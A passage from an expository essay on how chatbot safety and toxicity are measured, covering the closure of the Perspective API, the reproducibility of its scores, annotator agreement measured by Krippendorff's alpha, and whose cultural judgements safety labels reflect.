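A new fault is a better test of how much human judgement the method needs, because the shared data may not cover it. In *Using In-Context Learning to Improve Dialogue Safety*, Meade and colleagues concede that people may have to write the demonstrations. Preparing ten conversations is still far less work than preparing several thousand.

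Written policies also save a lot of labour. Suppose an expert who costs $100 an hour spends 20 hours writing and testing a page of policy, and the operator buys 518 labelled replies to check it, the number Mu and colleagues used to tune their grader. At $1.30 per label, the total is about $2,700, roughly a quarter of the $10,400 that 8,000 dialogues would cost. The next change to the policy might take only an hour.

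Researchers who work with written guidelines still use human labels to measure the results. *DialGuide* (2022), which tests whether chatbots can follow a developer's guidelines, scored safety with a classifier trained on the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset. Crowdworkers also judged 100 of the test cases.

Adding a new language can take more work than adding a new type of harm. The larger of Lees and colleagues' two models scored 0.977 on English, 0.974 on Chinese and 0.819 on Indonesian, where 1 is a perfect score. Translation can fill some of the gaps. Jigsaw once ran a competition that supplied only English training data for a test in six other languages, and many entrants translated the training data.

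However, translating a rule doesn't establish that people elsewhere accept it. *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?* (2025), a study of cultural bias in GPT-4, collected new rules of thumb from 88 people in American, Indian, Iranian and Chinese groups. Half were in the American group and only ten in the Chinese one, which is very few to represent a country's customs.

### The closure of Perspective

Human ratings also affect how researchers measure success. Perspective scored the results for Self-Debias, DExperts and TIDE, and *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) used it again in a replication of DExperts. Even *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), a study of how raters' identities affect their judgements, used Perspective to limit how much toxic text its raters saw.

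According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will stop working after December 31, 2026. Jigsaw says demand has fallen for a standalone tool of this kind, and it won't directly help users move to another one.

In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers need to build and govern their own measuring tools. They found 241 papers that use or study Perspective, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models and 29 that used it to filter training data. Jigsaw had good reason to retrain Perspective, since slurs and coded language change, but it didn't publish version numbers or a full list of changes, so researchers often couldn't tell which version had produced a score.

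Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the effect of these updates. In February 2023 they rescored the prompts in RealToxicityPrompts, which Gehman and colleagues had scored in 2020 or earlier. The number of prompts rated toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676, although the text was the same.

They also rescored text from 37 language models on HELM, a public benchmark then about six months old. The share of text rated toxic changed for 13 models, and one OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd. The least toxic models hardly changed position.

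Comparisons between detoxification methods changed too. One method, UDDIA, had a published average worst-case toxicity of 33.2%. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same text a few months later and got 23.6%. Anyone who compared the new figure with older results for other methods would have overrated UDDIA. When the researchers rescored all the methods together, UDDIA did worse relative to the others than it had in its own paper.

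Comparisons are safer when one team scores every method at about the same time, as Saglam and Kalogerias did by rerunning earlier methods alongside TIDE. Nobody will be able to repeat such a test with Perspective after the closure. Meade and colleagues had already chosen a safety classifier as their main measure because they doubted that Perspective's scores were reproducible. That classifier was also trained on human labels, but other researchers can keep a fixed copy of it.

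### What the scores mean

Perspective's scores are hard to interpret even without updates. Hartmann and colleagues report that Jigsaw normalised them on a set containing equal numbers of toxic and harmless texts. Suppose 90% of the texts with a certain score in such a set are toxic. On a website where only 2% of comments are toxic, about 16% of the comments with that score would be toxic:

(9 × 0.02) ÷ (9 × 0.02 + 1 × 0.98) = 0.16

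A toxic comment is nine times as likely as a harmless one to get this score. The same threshold can still produce mostly correct warnings on one website and mostly false alarms on another, depending on how common toxic comments are on each.

Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit missing from its published documentation. This wouldn't affect the 20-token continuations in most decoding experiments, but Perspective could miss abuse near the end of a long chatbot reply.

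Hartmann and colleagues also object to circular testing, in which one tool helps create a system and then grades it. A system that has learned the tool's mistakes will score well because the test contains the same mistakes. They list DExperts among the methods trained on Perspective's scores, but Liu and colleagues trained its expert models on human ratings and used Perspective's scores to select training text for a rival method. A weaker circularity remains, because the human raters had followed Perspective's guidelines.

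Saglam and Kalogerias's use of Detoxify to check TIDE has the same problem. Detoxify was trained on data that Jigsaw released for three competitions, so it probably shares some of Perspective's mistakes. TIDE's lead over RAD could be even smaller under a more independent scorer.

### What could replace Perspective

Hartmann and colleagues released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. Researchers can use this archive to compare a new scorer with Perspective, but not to score a new chatbot's output. For new work, the team recommends human labels where possible, or open classifiers with fixed versions. Researchers who use a language model as a judge should publish its settings and system prompt.

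They also set out ten requirements for a long-term successor. For example, it should identify the version that produced each result, take the conversation into account, report accuracy separately for each language and have more than one source of funding. People from the communities most affected by abuse should help define toxicity, and the scores should reflect how much people agree.

The researchers judge that none of the current tools meets even the requirements for fixed versions and a clearly defined purpose. OpenAI can change the model behind its moderation service without changing the name that users call. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma accept a written policy, but users rarely keep careful records of which policy they used. An operator can easily fix this second problem by saving a copy of both the model and the policy. The proposals are untested, and the researchers didn't estimate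 what they would cost.

A successor of this kind would need more human judgement than a simple toxicity score does. Raters would have to read whole conversations, in many languages, and the organisers would have to record who the raters were. That would mean holding more personal data about people who are often targets of abuse, a risk the researchers acknowledge.

### How much annotators agree

Human labels are a less solid standard than a single score suggests, because annotators often disagree. Researchers commonly measure this with Krippendorff's alpha:

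α = 1 − D_o ÷ D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement, and D_e is the disagreement expected if the same labels were distributed at random. For simple categories, D_o is the share of label pairs that differ. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

Suppose two people label ten remarks as "casual" or "needs caution" and agree on eight of them, so the observed disagreement, D_o, is 0.2. If they use each label ten times, the disagreement expected by chance, D_e, is 0.526 and Krippendorff's alpha is 0.62. Now suppose the eight remarks they agree on are all casual. Only two of the 20 labels are then "needs caution", so D_e falls to 0.189 and alpha to −0.06. The annotators still agree on 80% of the remarks, but they never both label the same remark "needs caution".

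Kim and colleagues report an alpha of 0.49 for ProsocialDialog's safety labels, which they call good agreement. The annotators disagreed about half as much as they would have if they had labelled at random. This is well below the thresholds commonly used in the social sciences, where researchers rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.8 and draw only tentative conclusions from data between 0.667 and 0.8.

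That convention is probably too strict for judgements about offence. Two careful people can disagree about whether a joke needs a cautious reply, and more training might only teach them to repeat the researcher's opinion. But alpha doesn't distinguish honest disagreement from carelessness or unclear instructions. Kim and colleagues published each annotator's label and written reason, so other researchers can examine the disputed cases.

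Many datasets lose information about where raters disagreed. Liu and colleagues left out comments that some but fewer than half of the raters had called toxic, so their expert models were not trained on many of the disputed comments.

### Whose judgement the labels record

ProsocialDialog's 212 annotators came from a fairly narrow group. All lived in the United States or Canada, and of the 85% who answered a survey, 73% identified as White, 62% as liberal-leaning and 20% as conservative-leaning. Kim and colleagues warn that their rules mainly reflect American culture and may privilege majority opinions.

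ProsocialDialog took 62% of its situations from an earlier collection, *Social Chemistry 101*, for which Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020) asked 137 workers to write 292,000 rules of thumb about everyday situations. The situations came from two Reddit forums, a set of short stories and Dear Abby, an American advice column. Of the workers, 89% were White and 94% had lived in the United States for at least ten years. ProsocialDialog in turn supplied the rules for GrounDial, including "You shouldn't smoke weed", which is not a universal norm.

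Forbes and colleagues also had 50 workers rate each of 400 rules. Workers tended to expect wider agreement with a rule if they were women, had more education, or lived in more urban areas or in states that usually voted Democratic. These associations were weak, with no coefficient much above 0.1. The study focused on North American norms, so it can't show how opinions differ between countries, and the published analysis doesn't compare racial groups.

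Evidence about other countries comes mainly from the scorers. Hartmann and colleagues cite research in which Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. Perspective also rated German text as more toxic than comparable text from elsewhere. These differences could come from the raters, their instructions or the choice of training text. Outsiders can't tell which, because Jigsaw didn't document who its annotators were.

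A labelling model can hide disagreement without resolving it. Suppose three people split two to one over whether a joke about a religion is offensive, so their votes show that the case is disputed. A model that labels the joke three times may give the same answer each time, and if it does this for every joke, alpha will be 1. Asking a model 32 times, as Banerjee and colleagues did, reduces random error but doesn't add another person's view. The probabilities that Constitutional AI uses as labels have a similar limitation, because a model can give one answer a probability near 1 even when people disagree.

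To find out whose views a model's labels match, researchers need ratings from many people whose backgrounds they know. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) uses 400 rules from Social Chemistry, which have 20,000 human ratings in total. The public dataset didn't include the raters' gender, age or income, so the researchers had to ask its creators for them.

Written policies at least make one set of judgements visible, so people can read a rule and object to it. But as Hartmann and colleagues point out, whoever writes the policy chooses the definition of toxicity. A single employee could replace the 212 annotators of ProsocialDialog. An operator could instead ask several communities to write their own policies, apply each policy to the same messages, and have people from those communities discuss the messages that get different verdicts.
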